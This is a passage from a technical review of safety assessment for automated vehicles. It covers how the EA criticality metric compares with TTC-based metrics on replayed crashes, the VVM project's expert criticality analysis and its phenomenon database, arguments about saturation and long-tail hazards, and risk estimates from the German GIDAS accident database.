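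In one replayed encounter, a merging manoeuvre at an intersection, EA rose to 1.21 m/s² and began to fall once one driver was braking at 1.42 m/s². Two-dimensional TTC, which extends TTC to sideways motion, kept falling until it reached its minimum of 1.64 seconds, when EA was down to 0.07 m/s² and the drivers had practically resolved the conflict. In a second encounter, a side-on crash in Hunan, EA was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 seconds before impact and 32 m/s² at 0.1 seconds, far more than any tyre can deliver. Both encounters had nearly the same EA at one point, and the outcome depended on whether a driver then braked.

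Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that EA gives every direction of acceleration equal weight, although the smallest acceleration that avoids the collision may lead into oncoming traffic or onto a pavement. EA covers only two road users at a time and does not account for how severe a collision would be. Like TTC and required deceleration, it has the same value on a dry road as on an icy one.

### Replaying the crashes

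The researchers compared the crashes with 44,180 conflicts that did not end in a crash, taken from five datasets of recorded traffic in Germany, China and the United States. An encounter counted as a conflict if the road users came within 50 metres of each other and TTC, or one of two extensions of it, dropped to 5 seconds or less.

The first experiment tested whether a metric gives higher values before crashes than in ordinary conflicts. It used four windows, which began 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds before impact and all ended 0.1 seconds before impact. Every tenth of a second in the window counted as one positive case, while each ordinary conflict contributed only its most dangerous moment. EA scored best in all four windows. In the 1.5-second window, its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.901, compared with 0.204 to 0.812 for the other metrics. With the threshold set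 so that 1% of ordinary conflicts triggered an alarm, EA flagged 76% of the pre-crash moments and two-dimensional TTC flagged 48%.

An AUPRC depends on how common positive cases are. Each crash contributed up to 15 positive cases in this window, so nearly a fifth of all cases were positive and random guessing would have scored about 0.18. The weakest of the metrics compared with EA was therefore hardly better than guessing. On a real road, where almost no conflict ends in a crash, the precision of every metric would be far lower. The crashes and conflicts also come from different sources, with the crashes reconstructed afterwards and the conflicts recorded live. Some of the separation may reflect that difference, although it should affect the other metrics too.

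In the second experiment, the researchers measured how long before a crash each metric would have given a warning. They set the thresholds so that 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.5% of the ordinary conflicts would trigger a false alarm. The table gives the median warning time in seconds.

| Metric | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
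| Anticipated collision time | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two-dimensional required deceleration | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Modified Emergency Index | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| TTC | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Anticipated collision time is another extension of TTC. The same team's earlier metric, the Modified Emergency Index, was designed for conflicts between road users who approach from the side (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)*).

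At the strictest threshold, EA's warnings came 0.6 to 0.8 seconds earlier than those of the TTC-based metrics, an increase of 120% to 267%. This gain is small but useful. To stop before a stationary obstacle on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking at a TTC of at least 0.9 seconds. A warning of 1.1 seconds is therefore just enough for automatic brakes that respond at once, while 0.3 seconds is much too short. On the slippery road from the earlier example, the car has to start braking at a TTC of 2.4 seconds, which is longer than EA's median warning at any of the four thresholds.

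Thresholds that give longer warnings also produce more frequent alerts. In city traffic, the loosest threshold would produce an alert every 3.8 minutes on average and the strictest one every 77 minutes. On motorways, the intervals are 11 and 220 minutes. An alert every 77 minutes might be acceptable if the car only eased off the accelerator, but not if it braked hard each time.

The scoring rule also affects the results, because a warning counts only if it continues without a break until the last recorded moment before impact. If a metric jumps to infinity for an instant because the predicted paths no longer meet, it gets no credit for any warning before the jump. This rule is sensible for a warning light, which must not flicker, but less suitable for a metric that triggers the brakes, since a car that has started to brake is already slower when the warning lapses.

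The third experiment compared crashes and conflicts at matching moments. It measured how much knowing each metric's value reduces uncertainty about whether an encounter will end in a crash, as a share of the largest possible reduction.

| Time before impact | EA | Two-dimensional TTC | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| 2.0 s | 33% | 16% | 9% |
| 1.0 s | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| 0.1 s | 99% | 97% | 31% |

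Ordinary TTC performs poorly even just before impact, probably because it considers motion in only one dimension and many of the encounters involve crossing or turning. Two-dimensional TTC is a fairer comparison, and EA outperforms it most between one and two seconds before impact. Three seconds before impact, even EA removes little of the uncertainty. Adding ordinary TTC to EA achieved only 0.4% of the possible reduction in uncertainty, whereas adding EA to TTC achieved 38%.

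There is strong evidence that EA outperforms the comparison metrics on this data, but the same researchers designed EA, chose the comparison metrics and ran the tests. They have published their code, so others can repeat the comparison on different crashes.

Such results can change considerably with the data. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the original Emergency Index, the forerunner of the modified one, on two American studies that recorded ordinary people's driving. Across the thresholds that caught at least 90% of the dangerous events, the index left an average of 84% of the safe sequences unflagged in the smaller study, 100-Car, but only 45% when tested on crashes from the larger one, SHRP2. Two-dimensional TTC fell from 80% to 52%, while GSSM, a measure learned from recorded driving, fell only from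 83% to 77%. One possible reason is that the 100-Car events include near-crashes, in which somebody avoided the collision, while the SHRP2 events were all crashes.

Li and colleagues did not test EA, and they also compared existing metrics with their own method. Their average warning times for the Emergency Index, 3.5 seconds on 100-Car and 2.1 on SHRP2, are not comparable with the much shorter times in the crash replay, because Li and colleagues count from the first moment a metric crosses its threshold, even if it drops back, and their safe sequences exclude any braking harder than 1.5 m/s².

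### Danger before the conflict

The crash replay can show which metric ranks encounters best once a conflict has begun and how many seconds of warning it gives, but not how to recognise danger before that point. The crash records start three seconds before impact, and the screening admits only encounters in which some version of TTC has already fallen to 5 seconds. Both sets therefore exclude cases such as a car driving too fast past a parked van when nobody is behind the van.

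The replay also gives every metric the positions of both road users throughout, even when one is hidden from the other. If a pedestrian walks at a steady pace from behind the van into the path of the car, EA can rise while the van still hides the pedestrian, and the replay would count those tenths of a second as warning time. A real car could not calculate EA until its sensors had detected the pedestrian, so the published warning times are upper limits for crashes that involve occlusion.

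Statistical methods that estimate crash rates from conflicts have a similar gap. Extreme value theory, for example, uses the most severe recorded conflicts to estimate how often crashes occur, since a short recording is unlikely to contain any. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that this calculation excludes situations that are not conflicts. The paper proposes a measure for one such situation, in which a driver accelerates towards the car in front during ordinary following. The measure can indicate risk before a conflict begins, but only if the car has already detected another vehicle.

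## Deriving the factors by expert analysis, and whether the list can be complete

A vehicle can slow down for a parked van or a wet road only if its developers knew beforehand that these matter. The VVM project's criticality analysis is meant to identify such circumstances. Neurohr and colleagues want it to identify phenomena and their causes, and also to produce abstract scenarios, which formally describe a type of traffic situation but leave details such as exact speeds open. Westhofen and colleagues expect the analysis to produce a finite catalogue of such scenarios, from which developers can derive requirements and test cases. They also expect an argument that the catalogue covers the domain, which is much harder to provide than the catalogue itself.

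### The procedure, applied to occlusion

Analysts first propose a phenomenon at a suitable level of abstraction. In their worked example, Neurohr and colleagues chose occlusion, with concrete versions such as "occluded pedestrian" and "occluded vehicle". "A white delivery van at a crossing" would be too narrow, because a hedge can also hide a pedestrian, while "poor visibility" would be too broad, because it also covers fog and darkness.

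The analysts then turn the phrase into a definition that software can check against data. Neurohr and colleagues made this step explicit after searching drone recordings and accident files, because software cannot find a phenomenon that nobody has defined precisely. They summarise the method from a master's thesis by Arlena Wellßow. Analysts first describe the phenomenon in ordinary words, preferably from a fixed vocabulary, and then translate this into a description logic, a formal language that lets software draw conclusions from definitions. The terms come from A.U.T.O., an ontology of urban traffic that defines a bicyclist, for example, as a human who rides a bicycle.

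A definition of "occluded pedestrian" could require an observer, a pedestrian, and an opaque object that crosses the straight line between them. Two analysts who apply it to the same recording should find the same cases. Description logics handle time badly, so Wellßow suggests adding temporal logics. An analyst would need one to express that a van hid the pedestrian until a second before the pedestrian stepped into the lane.

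Next, the analysts look for evidence that the phenomenon accompanies danger. They need data, a criticality metric that responds to the phenomenon, and a threshold for a sufficient association. For occlusion, Neurohr gave a rougher indicator in 2021, finding that it was involved in 2,701 of 12,394 urban accidents (22%) in a German database. This share alone does not establish an association, because parked cars often block views in cities and occlusion could be just as common in uneventful drives.

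If the association is too weak, the analysts can change the phenomenon, and they discard it if that does not help. Suppose occlusion in general has little effect on the metric because most parked cars hide nobody. The analysts could narrow the phenomenon to "occluded pedestrian near a crossing". If they had instead started with "pedestrian behind a delivery van" and found only a few cases, they could broaden it to "pedestrian behind a parked vehicle".

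A phenomenon that is sufficiently associated with criticality may already have an explanation. Someone who has modelled how a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian can reuse most of that model for a bus at a stop, or skip the causal analysis. The approach depends on such overlaps, because a manageable catalogue can cover an endless variety of situations only if many of them share a cause.

Otherwise the analysts draw a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For occlusion, the arrows could run from parked vehicles to a blocked view, then to late detection, then to harder braking. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* supplied the mathematical basis for this step. Each model applies only within a stated context, such as a junction without roadworks.

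To test the model, the analysts check whether the supposed causes explain when occlusion occurs, and whether occlusion explains the measured criticality. If either explanation fails, they revise the model but keep the phenomenon, because the association remains even when the explanation is poor. If both hold and the effect is large enough, they add the phenomenon, its explanation and the matching scenarios to the catalogue and move on to the next candidate.

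On Neurohr's slides, the loop ends once the analysts have explained every phenomenon in the data. The project did not get that far. In 2023, Neurohr and colleagues reported that identifying and formalising phenomena had reached "a quite high degree of completion", but the team had estimated associations, tested causal models and specified abstract scenarios for only a few examples. Still, an annex to ISO 34502, an international standard on test scenarios for automated driving, describes the procedure.

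### Factors for any driver and factors for sensors

Wellßow names guided brainstorming, accident databases, video recordings of critical scenarios and driving-school catalogues as sources of candidates. Each makes up for some weaknesses of the others. Accident files contain details that experts might not think of, but they omit near misses and depend partly on the memories of the people involved. Experts can propose hazards that no database records. Driving schools have extensive experience, but they teach people, who can already tell a real cyclist from a picture of one in an advertisement on a bus.

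The project first collected 166 candidate factors that matter in human traffic, then turned to sensors. This division comes from *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation* (Damm and Galbas, 2018), a proposal from the research institute OFFIS and Bosch. Damm and Galbas suggested assuming at first that the vehicle observes everything perfectly, so that any remaining danger comes from the traffic or the vehicle's decisions. Engineers would then add the weaknesses of each type of sensor, which Damm and Galbas wanted to find by driving test vehicles along instrumented roads and comparing the sensor output with recordings from the roadside equipment.

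Neurohr and colleagues distinguish three levels of perception.

| Level | What the vehicle observes | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception | every object that matters for the task, without error | it registers the pedestrian behind the van |
| Perfect technology | everything that an idealised sensor can register | its camera has unlimited resolution but cannot see through the van |
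| Real technology | what an actual sensor and its software report | low sun overexposes the image, or the software misclassifies the pedestrian |

With perfect perception, the van hides nothing from the car, but it still matters because the pedestrian may not be able to see the car. Occlusion becomes a problem for the car itself at the level of perfect technology. Analysts can deduce this from the definition of a camera before anyone builds the vehicle.

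For faults of real technology, however, analysts have to observe the faults in a particular implementation and then generalise. They therefore cannot finish this part of the list before the hardware and software exist, and a software update may change it.

### The database of phenomena

By 31 March 2022, the project's database contained 299 phenomena at various levels of abstraction. The database, which replaced a spreadsheet, stores them as a network in which each phenomenon is a node and each relation is a link. A phenomenon can have several tags.

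| Tag | Number of phenomena |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | 111 |
| Perception | 108 |
| Unpredictability | 89 |
| Behaviour | 75 |
| Space | 65 |
| Human | 35 |
| Environment | 32 |
| Communication | 28 |
| Time | 13 |
| Complexity | 11 |

Further labels show which kind of perception a phenomenon affects, and whether it does so even with perfect technology.

| | Perfect technology | Real technology |
|---|---|---|
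| Human | 16 | 31 |
| Camera | 32 | 35 |
| Lidar | 28 | 22 |
| Radar | 21 | 22 |
| Perception software | no label | 23 |

An engineer can use a one-line query to retrieve the 32 phenomena that affect even a perfect camera, and a developer whose vehicle has no lidar can leave out the lidar entries. The similarity between the two columns for the three sensors is a little surprising, since real devices have faults that ideal ones lack. The analysts may have been unable to examine the faults of actual hardware in much depth because they were not analysing a specific vehicle.

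The links show how much of the procedure the team had carried out by then. 308 links run from a more abstract phenomenon to a more concrete one, each paired with a link in the opposite direction, and 283 connect phenomena that reinforce each other. Only 17 are labelled "could lead to", which the team introduced as a first hint for causal models. Another 36 links record partial evidence. If each of these 36 belongs to a single phenomenon, at least 263 of the 299 phenomena had no evidence recorded in the database, although the separate search of accident files covered 116 of the original candidates.

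A finite list of factors also leaves very many combinations. The 299 phenomena form 44,551 pairs and about 4.4 million triples, and the database marks at most 283 of the pairs as mutually reinforcing. Some pairs are impossible, and others consist of a phenomenon and its own abstraction. But combinations count as phenomena too, so the analysis is manageable only if there are good reasons to ignore nearly all of them, such as a causal model in which two factors act independently.

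### The two assumptions

The procedure rests on two assumptions about traffic:

1. The number of relevant phenomena is limited and manageable.
2. The relevant phenomena leave traces in a growing body of information.

If there are too many phenomena, the analysts never finish. If some leave no traces, the analysts may finish without noticing the gaps.

The project's claims have become more cautious. On Neurohr's slides from May 2021, the assumption about traces leads to "completeness" of the results, but on the slides of Neurohr and colleagues from November 2023, it leads to "saturation". A project poster, Neurohr's *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Driving Systems (I)*, lists "possibly saturation claims" among the contributions to a safety argument.

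A complete catalogue contains every relevant phenomenon, whereas an analysis reaches saturation when more knowledge and data no longer reveal new unexplained associations that are sufficiently strong. An analysis can therefore reach saturation with an incomplete catalogue if the missing phenomena do not show up in the available information.

Neurohr and colleagues say they do not claim that a complete catalogue is possible. They think both assumptions are likely to hold in some form, but call the evidence inconclusive. They also limit this evidence to passenger cars at Levels 4 and 5 that use cameras, radar and lidar in German cities.

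### Reasons to expect saturation

Neurohr and colleagues credit the idea of saturation to Damm and Galbas, who argue that nobody could learn to drive after a reasonable amount of training if traffic had no underlying structure. This makes it plausible that a limited number of concepts is enough for most driving. It is weaker support for a manageable list of factors, because learner drivers already have some eighteen years of general experience. They know, without having met either case in a driving lesson, that a child may follow a ball into the road and that a mattress may fall off a car roof.

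A further argument comes from formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements. A moving vehicle has infinitely many possible states, since its speed and position vary continuously, but researchers have proved the safety of some such systems with a finite number of yes-or-no statements. For a lane change, the statements might be that the gap is large enough, large enough only for a skilled driver, or too small. This works because tiny differences rarely affect the outcome. For example, a pedestrian who steps out 20.1 metres ahead poses practically the same problem as one who steps out at 20.0 metres. Damm and Galbas acknowledge that traffic is much more complex than the systems in those proofs, and that the probabilities of many disturbances are unknown.

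They also define a limited form of completeness, relative to a database. A set of hazards is complete in this sense if the probability that it omits a factor that is in the database and contributed to an accident there is below a chosen limit. Software builds such a set by starting with known hazards and searching for accidents that they do not explain. Suppose a car leaves the road in a bend and hits a tree. "Wet road" is not a sufficient explanation, because other cars take wet bends safely. The software would refine it to "enough water for aquaplaning" and continue until it has explained every type of accident in the database.

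This is a stricter test than checking whether an accident involved any phenomenon on the list. Neurohr (2021), in *VVMethods Approach for dealing with Edge Cases*, reported that 94 urban accidents, fewer than 1% of those analysed, involved none of the listed phenomena. The slides suggest that those accidents may be irrelevant to automated vehicles or that the list may be incomplete. The list includes entries such as "intersection" and "presence of vulnerable road users with road access", which apply to a large part of city traffic. An accident at an intersection therefore counts as covered even if its actual cause is missing from the list, so the number of unexplained accidents could be much higher than 94.

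As more direct evidence of saturation, Neurohr and colleagues cite preliminary data on recorded manoeuvres from Hartjen and others (2020). But manoeuvres are a favourable case, because drivers use only a few kinds, such as turning, overtaking and changing lanes, and any busy junction shows most of them within hours. The causes of accidents include much rarer events, so new causes could continue to turn up long after the list of manoeuvres has stopped growing.

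A better test would plot the number of new phenomena against the amount of material the analysts have examined. The project's published totals cannot be used for this, because the increase from 166 candidates to 299 entries came while the analysts were widening the search from human traffic to sensors. The increase is therefore not evidence for or against saturation.

### The long tail

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, accepts that generalising from observed road data to classes of unusual situations helps. But he warns that surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a great many events are each very rare but together common. In that case, developers could not make a vehicle safe simply by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them.

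A rough calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose that 10% of accidents have very rare causes, each of which accounts for one accident in 100,000. There would then be 10,000 such causes. In a database of 12,394 accidents, the probability that a given cause appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^12,394 ≈ 0.12.

About 8,800 of the 10,000 causes would be missing, and they would account for almost 9% of future accidents. Doubling the database would still leave about 7,800 undiscovered. New causes would appear often enough for analysts to notice that the list was incomplete, but only if they recorded causes in enough detail. If they filed every case under a broad heading such as "object on road", the list would seem to have stopped growing.

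Supporters of criticality analysis can answer that the headings are meant to be broad. A carnival float beside a crossing is rare, but it hides pedestrians just as a van does, and in both cases the vehicle should slow down until its view is clear. The number of rare cases then matters less than whether those in the same class need the same response. They plausibly do for occlusion and slippery roads, because geometry and friction work the same way whatever blocks the view or covers the road.

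The answer is less convincing for machine perception. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. For a human driver, and for a catalogue of phenomena, this is simply a child near the road. Recognition software might still fail because of the colours, and a brainstorming session probably could not predict which colours cause trouble. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, point out that slight changes in a learned model's input can significantly change its output. It is therefore much safer to assume that the factors affecting any driver are manageable in number than to assume the same of faults in perception software.

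No list will contain every surprise, so a vehicle also has to cope with unlisted situations. Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" here, but wants the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. If the vehicle has to request this assistance, it must first detect that it needs help.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, offer one way to recognise unfamiliar conditions. They note that experts often describe a system's operating conditions incompletely, and they derive the description from recorded data. Each recorded condition xᵢ, a list of values such as speed and visibility, receives a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at xᵢ and falls towards 0 as x moves away from it. The method combines these functions into one:

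α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

A condition x counts as familiar if α(x) reaches a threshold. If the only recorded condition nearby is two standard deviations of the bell curve away, α(x) is about 0.14, and at three it is about 0.01.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on an aviation example, so its value on the road is unproven. The method also covers only the quantities someone has chosen to record. A system that monitors only speed, rain and visibility would classify the scene with the child in the raincoat as familiar.

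### A changing world and incomplete sources

Even a perfect list would go out of date. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "open context" for the unstructured, public environments in which automated vehicles operate. New types of vehicle appear there and rules change. Rental e-scooters, for example, arrived in German cities in 2019 and brought fast, quiet and barely visible road users to places where drivers did not expect them. Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) notes, in discussing mileage statistics, that every change in the environment can invalidate earlier experience. The same reasoning applies to a claim that the list has reached saturation.

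Damm and Galbas warn that a scenario catalogue will not be enough to approve vehicles in regions where the hazards, or their probabilities, differ significantly from those in the database. A German catalogue would need a thorough review before anyone used it in Mumbai, or even in a German village.

Neurohr and colleagues accept that new phenomena may emerge, and conclude that anyone who claims saturation has to keep updating the information and checking it for new associations. Damm and Galbas propose a similar process run by an independent public body. Vehicles would report near misses and other unexpected events to the body's database, and the body would analyse the reports and pass the lessons on to all vehicles. Continuous safety monitoring would replace a single approval before sale.

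Nolte and colleagues likewise argue that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it. They want new evidence of underestimated risk to trigger a reassessment and software updates, and in severe cases a halt to the whole fleet. These measures would limit how often a new hazard causes harm, but would not protect the people involved the first time unless the vehicle was already driving cautiously for some other reason.

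Saturation may also mean only that no more factors can be found in the sources used. Neurohr and colleagues give examples of what particular sources miss. Drones are unlikely to record traffic in hail or heavy rain. A fixed measuring station is of little use for studying special infrastructure, such as tram rails that cross the road. Road friction cannot be reconstructed from recorded movements alone. The accident database could not be searched for 50 of the 166 original candidates. More data of the same kind would not fill these gaps.

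For this reason, Neurohr and colleagues speak of saturation only relative to the available information. They also use the list of phenomena to decide which data to collect next. For instance, they would study friction using test vehicles whose sensors let them estimate it. The 50 candidates also show that experts can think of phenomena that a large database cannot reveal. Phenomena are most likely to remain undiscovered if no expert has thought of them and no instrument records them.

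### Who decides what is relevant

The assumption of a limited number depends on the words "relevant" and "manageable", and Neurohr and colleagues concede that the analyst has to interpret both. If analysts require a stronger association before they call a phenomenon relevant, the list becomes shorter. If they have better software, they can manage a longer list. In the extreme case, analysts call relevant only what they can manage, which makes the assumption true by definition.

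To make the claim that the list is complete testable, the analysts would have to fix the metric, the threshold and the level of abstraction before they begin. Two teams could then analyse the same domain separately. Suppose each team finds 200 phenomena, 160 of which are on both lists. Each team has then found 80% of the other's phenomena. If the teams work independently and all phenomena are equally easy to find, each has found about 80% of the total, which would be about 250. Together they have found 240, so about 10 are missing. The real number missing would probably be higher, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

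### Other systematic routes

Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, which are specific conditions in a scenario that lead a particular system to behave hazardously. They start with one system and its design, whereas criticality analysis starts with the traffic. According to Neurohr and colleagues, engineers can turn criticality phenomena into triggering conditions once they have specified the vehicle and narrowed the operational domain to that vehicle's operational design domain. For example, "occlusion" might become "a parked vehicle taller than the car's roof sensor hides a pedestrian until the car is less than 20 metres away".

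Such a triggering condition is much easier to test than a general class of danger, but each manufacturer has to find its own, and can do so only once a design exists. The standard does not guarantee a complete list either, since developers may overlook a triggering condition as easily as a phenomenon. A shared catalogue of phenomena would at least give them a common starting point.

Another way to derive the factors is to start from a systematic description of the operating environment. The six-layer model, which German researchers developed for highways and adapted for cities, divides traffic into the road network and traffic signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses a version of it to derive 21 behaviours that an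 automated vehicle must master. Eight are for highways, eight for cities and five for hubs, the enclosed sites where vehicles queue and dock. Docking is included because the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company.

Combining each behaviour with values from the layers produces families of test scenarios. "Avoiding pedestrians at a crossing", for example, can happen by day or by night, in dry weather or in rain, and with or without parked vehicles. The result is a list of what the vehicle must be able to do, but it does not show which conditions are dangerous or why, so developers would still need something like criticality analysis to choose among the combinations. Shinde and colleagues call the taxonomy illustrative, not complete.

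The VVM project tried a similar approach called SOCA. It divides a junction into zones and lists the options for each aspect of a situation in a table known as a Zwicky box, so that an engineer can go through all the combinations. The team applied it to a scenario in which parked cars hide a cyclist, and linked combinations to criticality phenomena. Such a table can, by construction, cover every combination of the options entered, but if nobody has entered "parked vehicle" as an option, occlusion will not appear in any of them.

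*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes ordering test cases by difficulty instead of listing factors. For a given road layout, a test becomes harder as the positions and speeds of the other road users leave the vehicle less freedom of movement. This matches one part of the definition of criticality, that danger rises as fewer ways to avoid harm remain.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, can brake at up to 8 m/s² and has no room to swerve. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and stops in the lane, any constant deceleration between 2.4 and 8 m/s² prevents a collision. At 20 metres, the range shrinks to between 4.8 and 8 m/s². At 10 metres, the car would need 9.6 m/s², so it cannot pass the test. Tests can be only partially ordered by difficulty, because some restrict the vehicle in different ways. For example, one may shorten the distance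 while another blocks the neighbouring lane, and neither is clearly harder.

An order of this kind helps define where testing should stop. Li and colleagues criticise most critical-scenario methods for generating situations that no vehicle with the same brakes could handle, so that even good systems fail. They also warn against tests that are too easy. For example, if nobody steps out from behind the van, a car that ignores the van passes as easily as one that slows down for it.

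The method does not find new risk factors, because someone has to choose the road layouts and traffic patterns first. Li and colleagues restrict it to nominal conditions, in which other road users obey the rules and there are no roadworks. This excludes several phenomena on the VVM list, including right-of-way violations, red-light running and lane closures.

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most behaved too inconsistently for testers to assume, as they usually do, that a system that passes a hard test will also pass an easier one of the same kind. A car may stop for a pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead and still hit one who appears at 30 metres. Even with a complete list of phenomena, developers would therefore have to test occlusion at many distances and speeds, because a single difficult test would not be enough.

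## What accident records show about the factors

Expert analysis identifies several hundred factors but provides little evidence about which ones matter most. Accident records can at least show how often each factor was present when people got hurt. The VVM project used the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), a joint venture of the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) and the car industry's research association. According to BASt's *Accident research*, GIDAS began in July 1999, and teams from Hannover and Dresden document about 2,000 injury accidents a year at the scene. *Real accident scenarios*, a presentation by the Dresden accident research company VUFO, gives an average of 3,500 pieces of information per accident, including vehicle damage, injuries and interviews with the people involved.

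Many of the files also contain the reconstructed paths of the vehicles. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), for example, uses these paths to test automatic brakes at intersections.

The sample under-represents German accidents with slight injuries. VUFO explains that some people see a doctor only hours or days after an accident that the police recorded as harmless, and the researchers almost never find out. The police are also more likely to notify the teams when injuries are clearly serious. Analysts usually correct for this bias by giving each accident a weight.

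### Searching the database

In *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Babisch, Neurohr and others searched these records for the project's first 166 candidate phenomena. The study, which Neurohr and colleagues summarise, covered urban accidents that involved a passenger car and injured somebody, or 15,417 of the 38,571 documented accidents. The team was able to translate 116 of the phenomena into database queries.

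The result is a matrix with a row for each accident and a column for each phenomenon. An entry is 1 if the phenomenon was present and 0 if it was absent. The next table shows four of the rows and one of the 116 columns.

| Case | Weight | Accidents it represents nationally | Injury | Crossing paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47415 | 1.089 | 13.4 | slight | 0 |
| 32474 | 0.743 | 9.2 | slight | 1 |
| 45433 | 0.468 | 5.8 | serious | 1 |
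| 24580 | 0.362 | 4.5 | serious | 1 |

The slight accidents have the larger weights, as one would expect from VUFO's explanation.

The published frequencies are based on 12,997 accidents, although the matrix has 15,417 rows. The percentages fit only the smaller number, which Schoenawa and Neurohr also give as the number of cases considered. Neurohr and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from the weighting, in which case 12,997 is the sum of the weights and not the number of files. For all three phenomena with published projections, the national figure is 12.34 times the count, which is also the ratio between the third and second columns of the table.

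An accident involves six phenomena on average when general and specific versions of the same factor are counted once. About 55% of accidents involve four to seven phenomena, 94 accidents involve none, and only four involve 16 or more. Occlusion is present in 2,978 accidents (22.9%), almost the same share that Neurohr reported in 2021.

### The risk formula

Babisch and others define the risk associated with a phenomenon C as

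R(C, s) = P(C) · P(A | C) · P(s | A, C),

where A is an accident, s is its severity, and all the probabilities refer to urban driving in Germany. They call the three terms exposure, controllability and severity. The names come from ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, quote its definition of controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. The name is a little misleading in the formula, since a high value of P(A | C) means that drivers often fail to avoid an accident.

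GIDAS contains only accidents, so it cannot supply the first two terms. But their product is the probability that the phenomenon and an accident occur together, and Bayes' theorem gives another way to calculate it:

P(C) · P(A | C) = P(C | A) · P(A).

P(C | A), the share of accidents in which the phenomenon was present, comes from the matrix. P(A) is the overall accident rate, which the published results imply is about 826 accidents per billion kilometres. Occlusion was present in 22.9% of accidents, or about 189 per billion kilometres. Of these, 17.2% caused serious or fatal injuries, so the rate of serious or fatal accidents with occlusion is 189 × 0.172, or about 32.5 per billion kilometres. The published value, presumably calculated without rounding, is 32.6.

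The researchers ranked the phenomena by their rate for accidents of any severity. The shares in the last column are calculated from these rates.

| Phenomenon | Accidents per billion km | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong braking by a road user | 476 | 58% |
| Intersection | 457 | 55% |
| Crossing paths | 455 | 55% |
| Pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users with access to the road | 373 | 45% |
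| Speed | 258 | 31% |
| Reduced friction | 203 | 25% |
| Road weather | 200 | 24% |
| Occlusion | 189 | 23% |
| High relative speed | 179 | 22% |
| Right-of-way violation by another road user | 168 | 20% |

The next ten include a bad road surface (132), dark clothing (126), passing a parked vehicle (113), small distance (108) and overtaking (84).

The top twenty factors contain far fewer than twenty separate hazards. For example, "small distance" and "small distance to a road user" both have a rate of 108, and "subject on road" and "pedestrian on road" have rates of 98 and 96. Each pair probably covers mostly the same accidents, counted once under a general heading and again under a specific one.

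### The missing exposure

The severity term equals 1 when accidents of all severities count, and P(A) is the same for every phenomenon, so the ranking depends only on how often each phenomenon appears in accidents. Neurohr and colleagues acknowledge that the order essentially reflects frequency, but they present the values as an example of estimating the association with criticality. Their project slides also use the ranking as the starting point for causal modelling.

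As with the share for occlusion from 2021, frequency in accidents cannot establish an association unless analysts also know how common the factor is in uneventful driving. If q is the share of accidents with the factor and e is the share of kilometres with it, the accident rate with the factor, divided by the rate without it, is

RR = [q / (1 − q)] / [e / (1 − e)].

For occlusion, q is 0.229. The value of e is unknown, and the conclusion depends entirely on it.

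| Share of urban kilometres with occlusion | Accident rate with occlusion relative to the rate without |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 23% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.4 |

Even the last row is conceivable if occlusion is defined broadly, because parked cars line many German streets. These streets also tend to have lower speeds, which could more than offset the danger, so the row would not prove that blocked views make driving safer.

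A case-control study avoids the problem by comparing people who had an accident with similar people who did not. *Pedestrian Road Traffic Injuries in Urban Peruvian Children and Adolescents* compares 100 injured children with 200 uninjured children. Of the injured children for whom the information was available, 89% walked to school, as did 85% of the uninjured children. Without the comparison group, the 89% could be mistaken for evidence that walking to school is dangerous. The odds ratio was 1.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.91, so the data are compatible with no effect. Larger streets and heavy traffic, however, raised the odds of injury.

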